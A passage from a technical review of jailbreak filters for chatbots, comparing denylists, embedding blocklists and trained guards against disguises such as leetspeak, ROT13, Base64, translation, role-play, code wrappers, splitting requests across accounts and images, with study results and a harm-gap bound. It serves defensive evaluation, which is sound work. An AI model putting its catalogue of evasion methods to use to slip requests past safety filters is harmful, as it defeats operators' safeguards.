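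In the contest's second phase, the organisers used this blocklist to stop participants from reusing successful attacks from the first. GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases, and text-embedding-3-large produced the embeddings. The organisers set each entry's threshold at the distance of its farthest paraphrase. They call this setting α = 1, but under their formula it corresponds to a small α, such as 5% with 19 paraphrases. This threshold is a per-entry version of the "pessimistic" threshold in *Beyond Red-Teaming*. When GPT-4o mini could not paraphrase a sentence, the filter used a common threshold calculated from the distances of all the other entries. If the organisers used the maximum there too, those sentences got the loosest threshold on the list.

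The published results don't show how well the blocklist worked. No submission in the second phase beat the full set of defences around GPT-4o mini, but the organisers had also updated two detectors, rewritten the LLM judge's prompt, added safety instructions to the system prompt and begun removing special tokens from the input. They say they cannot separate the effects of these changes. They also measured false positives on 1,000 real business emails from Enron, but published those results only for the other detectors.

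### Stored examples against trained classifiers

An operator with labelled embeddings can train a classifier on them instead of searching them. Galinkin and Sablotny of Nvidia compared the two approaches on 17,085 prompts, of which 1,580 were jailbreaks, using 80% for training and the rest for testing. For the search approach, they stored both jailbreaks and other prompts in vector databases and classified each test prompt by the average label of its 1, 3, 5 or 10 nearest entries. Cosine similarity worked far better than straight-line distance, which suggests that the embedding vectors did not all have the same length.

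The table shows results for the two best stores and two classifiers. One classifier is a neural network that used the same embeddings from Nvidia's NV-Embed model. The other is a random forest, which combines many decision trees and used embeddings from a Snowflake model. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Detector | Jailbreaks blocked | Other prompts blocked | Harm gap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
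| Nearest entry, NV-Embed | 88.0% | 3.1% | 0.85 | 0.793 |
| Ten nearest entries, NV-Embed | 87.4% | 4.1% | 0.83 | 0.754 |
| Neural network, NV-Embed | 86.9% | 2.4% | 0.85 | 0.824 |
| Random forest, Snowflake | 78.1% | 0.9% | 0.77 | 0.833 |

Galinkin and Sablotny ranked the detectors by F1, which puts both classifiers ahead of both stores. Ranked by harm gap, the nearest-entry store is level with the neural network and ahead of the random forest, which blocks fewer prompts, both harmful and harmless. But if only one request in a thousand were harmful, about 8% of the random forest's blocks would be correct, compared with about 3% of the nearest-entry store's.

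Only the NV-Embed rows compare the methods on the same embeddings, and there the difference is small. In five rounds of cross-validation, which repeats the test on different portions of the data, the neural network averaged an F1 of 0.823 and the nearest-entry store averaged 0.793. The network did better in four of the five rounds.

The classifiers did not transfer reliably to other data. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, the Snowflake random forest missed 81.3% of the jailbreaks. It missed only 4.4% on JailbreakHub, which Galinkin and Sablotny consider the most realistic test. However, JailbreakHub and most of their training data come from the same research project, so many of those prompts were probably in the forest's training data. Galinkin and Sablotny did not run the stores on either dataset, so it is unknown whether stored examples transfer better.

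The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because its LLM judge was GPT-3.5-turbo. Later evidence on embedding stores comes mostly from comparisons with other kinds of defence. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* tested five defences on six small open models, with 74 attack prompts for each pairing of model and defence. When an embedding store was the filter, roughly 25 to 30% of the attacks still succeeded against the larger models. Keyword and regex filtering did worse, with about 42% of attacks succeeding against Llama 3.2 3B. The best defence, a second model that checked the answers, reduced the success rate to about 9.5% for Llama 3.2 1B and to zero for two other models. These rates also reflect the target models' own refusals, and the test did not measure false positives because every prompt was an attack.

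### Matching the strategy of an attack

Two jailbreaks can use the same trick in very different words. An attacker might tell the model to play a chemist in one prompt and a security expert in another, but both prompts use a role to justify the request. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns*, built a filter that stores a description of the trick, which they call the "attack essence", instead of the prompt itself.

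To build the store, an LLM lists the strategies in each known jailbreak and combines them into a short summary. A check then confirms that the LLM has not refused the task, that the strategies and summary fit the prompt, and that the summary describes a general pattern rather than the harmful details. An embedding model then converts the summary into a vector.

The filter processes a new request in the same way. For "How can I kill a Python process?", the LLM describes a technical question about ending a process, so the word "kill" loses most of its influence. If any stored summaries are similar enough to the new one, the filter retrieves up to five of the closest, along with their original prompts, and an LLM classifies the request using these examples. If none are similar enough, an LLM classifies the request without examples. A match therefore never blocks a request by itself. Class-RAG,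 a moderation system from Meta, also uses retrieved examples as evidence.

Xiang and colleagues tested the filter in front of Qwen-plus, an Alibaba model, using known jailbreaks and variants they created by applying eight attack methods to those jailbreaks. For harmless prompts, they used XSTest and ordinary instructions that they had disguised with jailbreak techniques.

| Defence | Known jailbreaks that succeeded | Variants that succeeded | Harmless prompts blocked |
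|---|---|---|---|
| Essence matching | 5.8% | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Classifier trained on embeddings | 36.4% | 44.7% | 12.3% |
| Regexes | 46.0% | 65.2% | 8.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.0% | 42.4% | 8.3% |

The success rate was almost the same for known jailbreaks and variants, whereas the regexes and the embedding classifier did noticeably worse on the variants. The false positive rate was also impressively low, given that some of the harmless prompts were disguised. But the store was built from the known jailbreaks, and the variants were derived from them, so neither test used entirely new attacks. The totals also combine the effect of retrieval with the LLM's judgement, and a capable LLM might have blocked many of these requests without any examples.

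### Separate stores for prompts and strategies

GuardrailAgent has one store of about 2,400 jailbreak prompts and another of attack strategy summaries from 30 research papers. The filter first compares a request with the stored prompts and calculates a score from the three most similar. If the score is high enough, it blocks the request. Otherwise, an LLM checks the request against the strategy summaries. A separate agent uses a third store, of about 900 harmful answers, to check what the target model writes.

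In tests with ChatGLM3-6B, an older open model, GuardrailAgent detected 93.1% of jailbreaks before they reached the model, and 93.9% after it had also checked the answers. Chang and colleagues report that Llama Guard 4, the best of the alternatives they tested on both requests and answers, detected 72.0%. GuardrailAgent wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, and Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 0.1%. The harm gap, which is the detection rate minus the false positive rate, is therefore about 0.92 for GuardrailAgent and 0.72 for Llama Guard 4.

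GuardrailAgent detected every prompt based on AIM and DevMode, two well-known jailbreak templates, but those templates come from the same collection that supplied part of its store. It did less well on PAIR, in which an attacking LLM keeps rewriting a prompt until it works. It detected 70% to 77% of those attacks, depending on the target model, even though its store already contained some PAIR prompts.

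The harmless prompts were also fairly easy. Chang and colleagues generated them by asking ChatGPT for "legal and unharmful prompts", and only 100 of the 1,000 involved role-play. Both published examples of false positives involve role-play, as do many jailbreaks. If all 16 false positives were among the role-play prompts, the false positive rate for role-play prompts would be 16%.

The store can grow while the system is in use. When the request check misses a jailbreak but the answer check catches it, GuardrailAgent adds the prompt to the store. Chang and colleagues tested this by starting with no stored knowledge, and the detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attacks. Much of the improvement came from attacks based on fixed templates, since one stored copy resembles the others that use the same template. Prompts from PAIR and a similar method, TAP, were much harder to learn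 because they vary more. Automatic additions can cause false positives, for example if the system stores an encoded attack and then receives harmless text in the same encoding.

Chang and colleagues also measured how easily rewording defeats the prompt store. They had GPT-4o mini replace words with synonyms in 1,440 jailbreaks, for up to 20 rounds, until the similarity score fell below the threshold. This worked for 232 prompts (16.1%). The strategy check caught most of those, but 48 reached the target model and 20 succeeded. The success rate was 4.9% for the original prompts and 1.4% after rewording. Chang and colleagues suggest that replacing so many words damaged the parts that made the jailbreaks work.

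This protection adds a lot of overhead for a filter that runs on every request. Each check takes 6.8 seconds on average, uses about 10,000 tokens and costs around $0.006. Most of the delay comes from calls to the LLM that runs the checks.

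## What each kind of disguise does to the two filters

A disguised request has to get past the filter and still make sense to the target model. The disguise may change the request's letters, its wording, or where it appears. Denylists and retrieval blocklists fail on different kinds of disguise.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) sorts jailbreak techniques into seven families, based partly on 1,364 conversations in which students attacked an Italian language model. One family, encoding and obfuscation, includes misspellings, look-alike letters, split words and rewording. This section also covers role-play and splitting a request into fragments, which belong to other families but also change the text a filter checks.

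Suppose the recipe chatbot's operator wants to block a harmless question, "How do I make a lemon tart?" The denylist contains the substring `tart`, and the retrieval blocklist stores the whole question. Both filters block the undisguised question. Most published tests of disguised requests cover trained guards such as Llama Guard, so the claims here about the two list filters are inferences from how they work, except where a named study tested one.

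### Changed and invisible characters

A typo can turn "tart" into "tatr", and leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits or symbols, can turn it into "t4rt". A user can also put spaces or full stops between the letters, or leave out the vowels, so that "lemon tart" becomes "lmn trt". Some changes don't show on the screen. A user can replace the Latin "a" with a Cyrillic letter that looks like it but has a different character code, or insert zero-width characters from Unicode, the standard that assigns these codes, into a word.

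None of these versions contains the string "tart", so the denylist matches nothing. Adding the variants to the list doesn't help much. Replacing one letter of "tart" with another gives 4 × 25 = 100 strings, without counting digits or spaces. Some of these are ordinary words, such as "part" and "dart", so a list with all of them would block a question about which part of a leek to eat.

The embedding changes more gradually. An embedding model's tokenizer splits an unfamiliar spelling into tokens that carry little of the word's meaning. But "How do I make a lemon" is still intact, so one typo probably lowers the similarity to the stored question without taking it below the threshold. Changing every important word might take it below. The result also depends on the embedding model, because the software for some models removes invisible characters before tokenizing the text.

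The target model has very little to decode, and Bassani and Sanchez (2025) note in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* that most LLMs understand prompts altered in this way. They tested 15 moderation models: 13 trained guards and two versions of Mistral, a general-purpose model, prompted to act as a guard. They did not test either of the two list filters. They used 100 clearly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones. A program picked out the keywords in each prompt and altered only those, with one typo per keyword or one of six kinds of camouflage, such as leetspeak or vowel removal.

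Llama Guard 3 8B, the most downloaded of these guards, missed 1 of the 100 unsafe prompts in plain English. It missed 6 to 13 with typos, depending on the kind, and 2 to 22 with camouflage, where vowel removal was the most effective. An attacker who could choose the most effective version of each prompt would get 20 past the guard with typos and 32 with camouflage. Putting spaces between the letters of each keyword defeats any denylist that searches for the unspaced word, but it got only 3 prompts past the guard.

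All four IBM Granite Guardian models missed at most 7% of the camouflaged prompts, even when the attacker could choose the best version. But they also blocked 92% to 99% of the safe prompts in leetspeak, which suggests that they were reacting to the odd spelling.

### Encodings and ciphers

An encoding rewrites the whole text by a fixed rule. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, which turns the example into "Ubj qb V znxr n yrzba gneg?" Base64, which programs use to send data as plain text, turns it into "SG93IGRvIEkgbWFrZSBhIGxlbW9uIHRhcnQ/".

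The denylist doesn't find "tart" in either the ROT13 or the Base64 version. The operator could add "gneg", the ROT13 form, but there are 24 other ways to shift the alphabet. Base64 is harder to list because it encodes three characters at a time, so the code for "tart" depends on where the word falls in the sentence. An encoded request usually comes with instructions that tell the model how to decode it. A denylist could match the word "Base64" in those instructions, but it would then also block programmers' ordinary questions about Base64.

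An embedding model may have been trained on some encoded text, but it produces its list of numbers in one pass, without a decoding step. The numbers probably reflect that the text looks like code and contain little information about lemon tarts. The request then lies far from the stored question, so the retrieval blocklist allows it.

The target model has the hardest task in this class. It must recognise the code and convert it piece by piece, and one wrong letter can change a word.

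Bassani and Sanchez also put the prompts into ROT13, Morse code and Unicode character numbers. The results for two of the trained guards show why a test needs safe prompts:

| Form of the prompts | Llama Guard 3 8B: unsafe blocked | Llama Guard 3 8B: safe blocked | Granite Guardian 3 8B: unsafe blocked | Granite Guardian 3 8B: safe blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 99% | 0% | 100% | 1% |
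| Leetspeak in keywords | 90% | 21% | 100% | 92% |
| ROT13 | 26% | 3% | 96% | 95% |
| Morse code | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Character numbers | 29% | 48% | 100% | 100% |

When prompts are written in plain English, both guards have a harm gap of 0.99. In ROT13, Llama Guard's gap falls to 0.23 and Granite Guardian's to 0.01, although Granite Guardian still blocks 96% of the unsafe prompts. When prompts are written as character numbers, Llama Guard blocks more safe prompts than unsafe ones. This may partly reflect the choice of prompts, because Bassani and Sanchez don't say that the safe and unsafe sets were matched by subject.

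Two models of the same family can also give opposite results. Granite Guardian 3 8B allowed every prompt in Morse code, while the smaller Granite Guardian 3 2B blocked every one. Bassani and Sanchez suggest that the guards were probably never trained on ciphers, since most of them were trained on datasets derived from one collection of ordinary conversations. Some newer guards, such as DecipherGuard, try to decode a request before classifying it.

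### Another language or script

In French, the question is "Comment faire une tarte au citron ?" The denylist blocks it only because "tarte" happens to contain "tart", so a whole-word entry would miss it. In Italian, the question is "Come si fa una crostata al limone?", which neither kind of entry matches. A denylist needs separate entries for every language the target model handles, and for English words written in other scripts, such as Greek or Cyrillic.

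A multilingual embedding model places translations of a sentence near each other, so a store of English examples can match an Italian request. An embedding model trained mainly on English may place the Italian request almost anywhere. The target model usually has little trouble understanding requests translated into widely spoken languages, although it may do worse in languages with little training data.

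*Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation* (Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, 2026) tests how two embedding filters handle requests in a different language. The filters protect a Japanese chatbot that answers questions about export controls. They block anything off topic, so they work more like an allowlist than a blocklist. The first, a centroid filter, averages the embeddings of 86 suitable questions and blocks any request whose similarity to that average is too low. The second, a support vector machine (SVM), is a classifier trained on the same 86 questions and 86 off-topic ones to separate suitable from unsuitable requests with a flat boundary.

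Rzepka and colleagues translated 34 off-topic questions into English and ran each filter with five embedding models. The centroid filter blocked all 34 with three of the models, 28 with the fourth and 27 with the fifth. The SVM blocked 33 or 34 with every model.

These figures may overstate the filters' accuracy, because the test contained no suitable questions in English. A filter that treats all English text as off topic would also block all 34. One of the perfect scores came from an embedding model trained only on Japanese, which probably did this. In a retrieval blocklist, the same weakness would instead let text through, because text that the embedding model cannot represent properly is far from every stored example.

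### Rewording and veiled expressions

The user can also reword the request in plain English, as in the earlier question about a pastry case filled with citrus curd. The denylist allows the reworded request, but retrieval blocklists handle this disguise better than any other.

In the GuardrailAgent test, replacing words with synonyms pushed only about one jailbreak in six below the similarity threshold. But those prompts were long and kept many words that could still match, so synonyms may more easily push an eight-word question below the threshold.

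A veiled expression goes further and hints at the subject without naming it, as in "How do I make the sharp yellow thing from the French bakery window?" This shares its first four words with the stored question but doesn't mention lemons or pastry. Its embedding is probably closer to those of questions about bakeries in general. The target model has to infer the subject from context, and it may misidentify it and explain how to make a lemon meringue pie. This risk grows as the user hides more of the subject.

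Bassani and Sanchez wrote veiled versions of their 100 unsafe prompts by hand, because automatic methods often changed the meaning. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 32 of them. The other non-Granite models missed 21 to 51, and the Granite models missed 3 to 9. Bassani and Sanchez did not test veiled versions of safe prompts, so their results don't show whether the Granite models detected the implied harm or blocked vague language in general, as they did with odd spelling.

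### Role-play and code wrappers

A wrapper leaves the request intact and changes the text around it. A user might write: "You are a baker in a stage play. In the next scene you teach your apprentice to make a lemon tart. Write your lines." Role-play alone doesn't evade an exact match if the request keeps the listed word, so the denylist blocks this prompt because it contains "tart".

The retrieval blocklist has more difficulty because its embedding has to represent the play, the scene and the apprentice as well as the tart. As the wrapper grows, the similarity to the stored question falls, but the target model can still answer the question by writing the scene. If the store contains a jailbreak with a similar wrapper, the filter may match that instead, but it may then also match harmless requests for dialogue.

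A code wrapper can defeat both filters. The request is split into parts and stored in a short program, often out of order, with an instruction to work out the program's output. If a split falls inside the word "tart", the denylist finds no match, and the embedding model may treat the whole text as mostly a programming question. The LLM must follow the program correctly to recover the request.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, measured this on a trained guard, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard. They took 100 unsafe prompts and disguised each in three ways. The guard blocked:

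- 72% of the plain prompts
- 50% when a template passed the request in fragments and asked the model to join them
- 20% when CodeChameleon, a published code-wrapper method, hid the request in a program
- 12% in Base64

This test had no benign prompts, so the last figure may mean that the guard recognised a few of the encoded prompts, or that it blocks about 12% of anything in Base64. Even the figure for plain prompts is much lower than the 99% that Bassani and Sanchez found for Llama Guard 3 8B, but they tested it on deliberately obvious unsafe prompts.

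Bassani and Sanchez tested CodeChameleon with both safe and unsafe prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B blocked between 19% and 84% of the unsafe prompts, depending on which of eight versions of the wrapper they used, and at most 2% of the safe ones, so it still detected some of the harm through the wrapper. A single figure such as 20% depends a good deal on the version chosen.

Another of their tests shows how a guard can learn to recognize the wrapper around a request instead of the request itself. The DeepInception template places a request inside several layers of fiction. Granite Guardian 3 2B blocked every prompt in this template, safe or unsafe. When Bassani and Sanchez reworded the template but kept its logic, the same guard missed 55% to 98% of the unsafe prompts, depending on the fictional setting. A retrieval blocklist that stores full jailbreak prompts has the same weakness, since most of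 the text in each entry is the wrapper.

Rzepka and colleagues tested a simpler kind of added text on their two embedding filters. They put one to five export-control terms, chosen at random from a list of 6,582, in front of each off-topic question. The table gives the share of 336 such questions that each filter blocked:

| Embedding model | Centroid, 1 term | Centroid, 5 terms | SVM, 1 term | SVM, 5 terms |
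|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Japanese–English model | 78% | 20% | 89% | 57% |
| Japanese BERT | 71% | 58% | 96% | 64% |
| multilingual-e5-large | 55% | 9% | 98% | 68% |
| bge-m3 | 71% | 29% | 97% | 70% |
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 99% | 100% | 98% | 51% |

Rzepka and colleagues conclude that the centroid filter resists added keywords better than the SVM. On these questions, that is true only with the last embedding model. With the other four, the centroid filter blocked fewer questions than the SVM. They suggest that the near-perfect result with the last model occurred because random terms dilute the question and push it away from the centre of the topic, but the same terms pulled questions towards the topic in the other rows. They also did not add terms to suitable questions, so the last filter may block any question that begins with a string of technical terms.

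For nine of the ten filters in the table, a few words were enough to move many requests across the boundary. A retrieval blocklist is easier to pass than a topic filter, because the request can move in any direction away from the stored examples instead of having to move towards one particular subject.

### Requests split over messages or accounts

Instead of asking about a lemon tart, the user could ask separately how to make shortcrust pastry, how to make lemon curd, and how long to bake a filled pastry case. None of these questions contains "tart", and each is less similar to the stored question than the original was. Each is a normal question, so the target model has nothing to decode, and the user combines the answers.

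If the questions come in one conversation, a filter can check them together, as PromptGate does and AISIX does not. This helps a denylist only if the joined text contains the listed string, and here it never does.

If the questions come from different accounts, even a filter that remembers earlier requests may fail to link them. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the requests that a service can link to each other from the requests whose answers reach the same person. If three accounts each ask one of the three baking questions, the accounts could belong to three strangers or to one person, and the service receives identical requests in both cases. Any filter that works only from those requests must make the same decisions in both, so it cannot stop the one person without also blocking the strangers.

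Sun and colleagues proved limits for an ideal filter that remembers every request and knows exactly what each answer would provide. If the attacker has a fixed plan and cannot retry, the outcome depends on how ordinary users behave. The filter can treat new accounts with suspicion if the attacker uses them while ordinary users request the same pieces from long-standing accounts, but this signal disappears if ordinary users also arrive through new accounts.

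Retries make the problem much worse. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a task needs n pieces, the filter blocks each attempt at a piece with probability b, and the attacker can try each piece r times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting every piece is:

success = (1 − bʳ)ⁿ

If a filter blocks 1% of such requests, an attacker with four pieces and one attempt at each succeeds 96% of the time. A filter that blocked half of them would be intolerable for ordinary users who need the same answers, and an attacker with seven attempts at each of the four pieces would still succeed 97% of the time.

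Sun and colleagues also tested this on 91 tasks of about four pieces each (365 in total), together with 11,393 benign requests for the same pieces. They allowed a filter to block at most 1% of those benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten filters stopped the attacks within these limits, not even one that was given the identity of the piece each request would supply. On kinds of task new to the filters, the attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and always by the second.

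The setting favours the attacker, who can create as many unconnected accounts as needed. Sun and colleagues also chose only tasks that split into pieces a filter ought to allow, so the figures don't show what share of real harmful requests can be split this way. Better matching of single requests won't help with those that can. Sun and colleagues suggest measures outside the text, such as reliable links between accounts or a cost for opening new ones.

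### Requests moved into an image

A user can upload a photograph of a handwritten card with the lemon tart question and type "Please answer the question on the card." The denylist and a text embedding model receive only the typed sentence, which is harmless and could accompany any other card. Trained guards that accept only text don't receive the picture either.

Putting a request in an image works only if the target model accepts images and can read the writing in them. If an operator adds image support to a chatbot without changing its text filter, the filter will miss requests that it would have blocked when typed.

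### The filter reads less than the model

All these disguises exploit the same difference. A denylist compares characters and nothing else. An embedding model represents the overall meaning of one piece of text, but it does not carry out instructions in that text. The target model can correct spelling, translate, follow a program, remember earlier messages and sometimes decode a cipher. A disguise works when it puts the request in a form that the target model can read and the filter cannot:

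usable disguises = forms the target model can read − forms the filter can read

A filter can become less effective without being changed. When an operator replaces the target model with a more capable one, the new model can understand more kinds of disguised requests, but the filter still catches only the kinds it caught before. A denylist that was adequate for a model that could read only English may have serious gaps when used with one that reads fifty languages.

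Trained guards have a narrower form of the same problem. Many are language models themselves, so they may be able to read more forms of text than they learned to judge. Giarrusso and colleagues describe a similar failure in chatbots, which earlier researchers named mismatched generalisation. A model's safety training uses a much narrower range of text than the training that taught it to read, so the model may understand a request in a form that its safety training never covered.

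A better filter can recognize more disguised requests, but it needs more computation, and one of the main reasons to use a list was that it needs little. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a filter that runs much faster than the model it protects cannot be reliable for every model and every disguise.

### When the target model can't read the disguise

The first term of the formula also limits the threat. If a filter allows a request written in ROT13 but the target model cannot decode it, the user gets a confused answer and no harm follows.

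In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried ROT13 and Base64 on three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B. None could decode ROT13, and the Llama model could not decode Base64 either.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, measured how often such disguises produce harmful answers. They encoded harmful prompts in Base64 or ROT13, or removed the vowels, and sent them without a filter to five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. ROT13 never worked, Base64 worked at most 1.5% of the time, and vowel removal at most 9%. The average success rate across all 15 combinations of model and disguise was 1.3%. In their main test, plain harmful requests succeeded 1.0% to 2.5% of the time, and on every model they succeeded more often than requests in Base64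 or ROT13.

These rates don't show whether the models failed to read the requests or read them and refused. FlipAttack, which reorders the request and gives clearer instructions for restoring it, did far better on the same five models, succeeding between 10% and 82% of the time. The low rates for ciphers therefore don't show that these models resist disguises in general.

Base64 also led to some harmful responses. On the two Qwen models, Orgad and colleagues gave about 21% and 18% of the responses a harmfulness score above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 30 of 150 prompts each. They say the attack had limited effectiveness because the average scores were only 0.14 and 0.11, but an operator would probably worry about 30 partly harmful answers. Coalson and Hong reported a success rate of 1.5% on the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but they used different prompts and counted only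 answers that a classifier labelled harmful, so the results are hard to compare.

Decoding ability is also difficult to measure. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) describes a direct test, in which a model is given encoded text and has to write out the original. If every prompt begins with the same instruction, a model can reproduce that instruction, miss the request itself and still get a high similarity score, so the test also checks for the important words. The paper applies this test to the base models behind two trained guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, and treats its measurements as valid for only three encodings with one model and four with the other. It warns that a missing measurement for the other encodings does not mean that the model decoded nothing.

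There is little evidence on more capable models. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) reports that prompting alone could not make Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 or two Qwen3 models write legible ROT13, even for a question about the capital of Hawaii. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, could. But a model might be able to read a cipher without being able to write in it. Bassani and Sanchez also cite earlier work in which LLMs understood enciphered messages and answered harmful requests in them.

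None of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026. Those models are better at most tasks that require careful work with symbols, so they can probably decode more than the small open models can, but that doesn't show whether they would answer a harmful request after decoding it. An operator can find out which disguises matter by giving the target model harmless encoded sentences and checking whether it answers them.

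The table shows what would happen to the lemon tart question under each class of disguise. The entries for the retrieval blocklist are mostly expectations, since few studies have tested one.

| Disguise | Example | Denylist with `tart` | Retrieval blocklist | What the target model must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed or invisible characters | "lemon t4rt" | Allows | Similarity falls with each changed word | Recognise the word |
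| Encoding or cipher | "yrzba gneg" | Allows | Probably allows | Decode the text, which several small models cannot do |
| Another language | "crostata al limone" | Allows, unless the foreign word contains "tart" | Blocks if the embedding model knows both languages well | Know the language |
| Rewording | "a pastry case filled with citrus curd" | Allows | Probably blocks | Nothing extra |
| Veiled expression | "the sharp yellow thing" | Allows | Probably allows | Guess the subject from context |
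| Role-play | Lines for a baker in a play | Blocks | Similarity falls as the wrapper grows | Play along |
| Code wrapper | A program that assembles the question | Allows if the parts cut through "tart" | Probably allows | Follow the program |
| Splitting | Separate questions on pastry, curd and baking time | Allows | Compares each question on its own and probably allows it | Nothing extra |
| Image | A photograph of the question | Checks only the typed text | Checks only the typed text | Read writing in images |

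## Why an unreadable request leads a filter to pass everything or block everything

A filter decides whether to block a request based on what it extracts from the text. If it extracts the same information from disguised harmful requests as from disguised benign ones, it cannot block one kind more often than the other, and its operator can only choose what share of all disguised requests to block. A plain denylist blocks none of them, and several common additions make it block nearly all of them.

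### The limit on the harm gap

A denylist checks only whether any entry matches the request. A retrieval blocklist computes a number, such as the request's similarity to the closest stored prompt. Two requests with the same number get the same verdict, regardless of their content.

To turn this into a limit, suppose a tester puts harmful requests and matched benign requests through the same disguise. Let z be a value that the filter can extract, such as a similarity of 0.4. H(z) is the share of the disguised harmful requests that produce z, and B(z) is the share of the disguised benign ones that do. If the filter blocks requests with value z with probability p(z), then:

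harm gap = Σ p(z) × (H(z) − B(z))

In most filters p(z) is either 0 or 1. The sum is largest when the filter blocks every value that is more common among harmful requests and allows all the others, which leaves only the positive differences. H and B each add up to 1, so the positive and negative differences cancel out, and the positive ones make up half of the total size. Statisticians call this half the total variation distance (TV):

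harm gap ≤ TV(H, B) = ½ Σ |H(z) − B(z)|

Suppose a retrieval blocklist sorts similarities into three levels. The table gives invented shares of harmful and benign requests at each level:

| Form of the requests | High (harmful / benign) | Medium (harmful / benign) | Low (harmful / benign) | Largest possible harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 80% / 10% | 15% / 30% | 5% / 60% | 0.70 |
| Typos | 10% / 5% | 30% / 25% | 60% / 70% | 0.10 |
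| Letter shift | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 0 |

When requests are in plain text, the best policy is to block only those at the high level. When they contain typos, the best policy is to block the high and medium levels, but this stops 30% of benign requests along with 40% of harmful ones. After a letter shift, every policy blocks the same share of harmful and benign requests.

The same happens to the recipe chatbot's denylist. Suppose it receives 100 questions about tarts, which the operator wants to block, and 100 about bread. In plain text, the entry `tart` might match 95 of the tart questions and 4 of the bread questions, because those 4 mention a sourdough "starter". If users write all 200 questions in ROT13, the entry matches none, so the filter passes everything. If the operator then adds a rule to block any text without recognisable English words, the filter blocks all 200.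 The harm gap is 0.91 in plain text and zero in both ROT13 cases.

A letter shift destroys no information, because anyone who knows the rule can reverse it. The filter loses the information when it reduces the shifted text to a value that has the same distribution for harmful and harmless requests. A new threshold or voting rule cannot help, because any calculation on that value also gives results with the same distribution for both. The filter has to extract something else from the text, for example by reversing the shift before it looks for matches.

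On real test sets, the harm gap is rarely exactly zero, because most disguises preserve some differences between harmful and benign prompts that have nothing to do with harm. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, the September 2026 study of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, harmful prompts averaged 86.0 characters and benign prompts averaged 73.8. The study calculated the harm gap that a rule could reach using length alone if it blocked as many prompts as the guard did. This ranged from 0.21 to 0.34 across the six combinations of guard and disguise in the main results. The guards did better in all six cases, but a filter with a gap of 0.2 on such a test set may have detected only that the harmful prompts were longer, and that difference may not exist in ordinary traffic.

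### Why the choice is all or nothing

A filter with a harm gap of zero could in principle block any share of disguised requests, for example by choosing at random. A formula from Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, shows why this is a poor choice. They studied attacks from an online game in which players try to get a password out of a language model, and they score a defence by weighing security against usefulness:

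value = (1 − λ) × security + λ × usefulness

The operator chooses λ, between 0 and 1, according to how much legitimate use matters. If each user sends one request, security is the share of attacks that the filter blocks, and usefulness is the share of legitimate requests that it allows. When the harm gap is zero, the filter blocks the same share p of both, so:

value = (1 − λ)p + λ(1 − p) = λ + (1 − 2λ)p

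The value is linear in p, so it is highest when the filter blocks everything if λ is below one half, and when it blocks nothing if λ is above one half. Blocking at a rate in between never beats the better extreme, and it also fails against anyone who tries again.

Pfister and colleagues note that blocking all input gives maximum security but makes the application useless. Blocking only the requests a filter cannot read is less extreme, because plain requests still get through.

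### Rules against odd-looking text

An operator can block unreadable requests by checking whether the text resembles ordinary language. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) does this with only a tokenizer. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text. Common words therefore become single tokens. Letter-shifted words are rare in that text, so the tokenizer splits them into short pieces.

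Zychlinski and Kainan illustrate this with 613 characters of Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the original into 128 tokens, an average of 613 / 128 = 4.79 characters per token. Shifting every letter three places along the alphabet raises the count to 294 tokens, an average of 2.09. The filter blocks text with an average below 2.92, so it allows the original and blocks the shifted version.

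The test used about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets, each encoded in five ways: binary, Base64, a letter shift, reversed text and leetspeak. With four different tokenizers, the filter distinguished plain prompts from encoded ones with 99.1% to 99.8% accuracy for each encoding. The thresholds appear to have been set on the same prompts, but this probably made little difference, since there was only one number to fit and so many prompts.

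These figures measure how well the filter detects encoding. Most of the prompts came from general collections, including one about the video game Dota 2, so most of the encoded prompts it correctly flagged were probably harmless. Each comparison used roughly equal numbers of plain and encoded prompts, so an accuracy of 99.1% means the filter flagged at least 98% of the encoded ones. If it flags harmless encoded prompts at that rate, its harm gap on encoded text cannot exceed 0.02, even if it catches every attack.

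The method is a useful addition to a denylist because it takes almost no extra computation, since the request must be tokenized for the target model anyway, and it works on texts as short as about three tokens. For requests that mix plain and encoded text, Zychlinski and Kainan average the number of characters per token over a moving window, which is five tokens long in their example. A window that short would probably also flag harmless serial numbers and access codes. The basic version also has trouble with Chinese and Arabic, where ordinary text has few characters per token, so Zychlinski and Kainan use a second tokenizer, from the older model GPT-2, to recognise such scripts.

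### Failing closed

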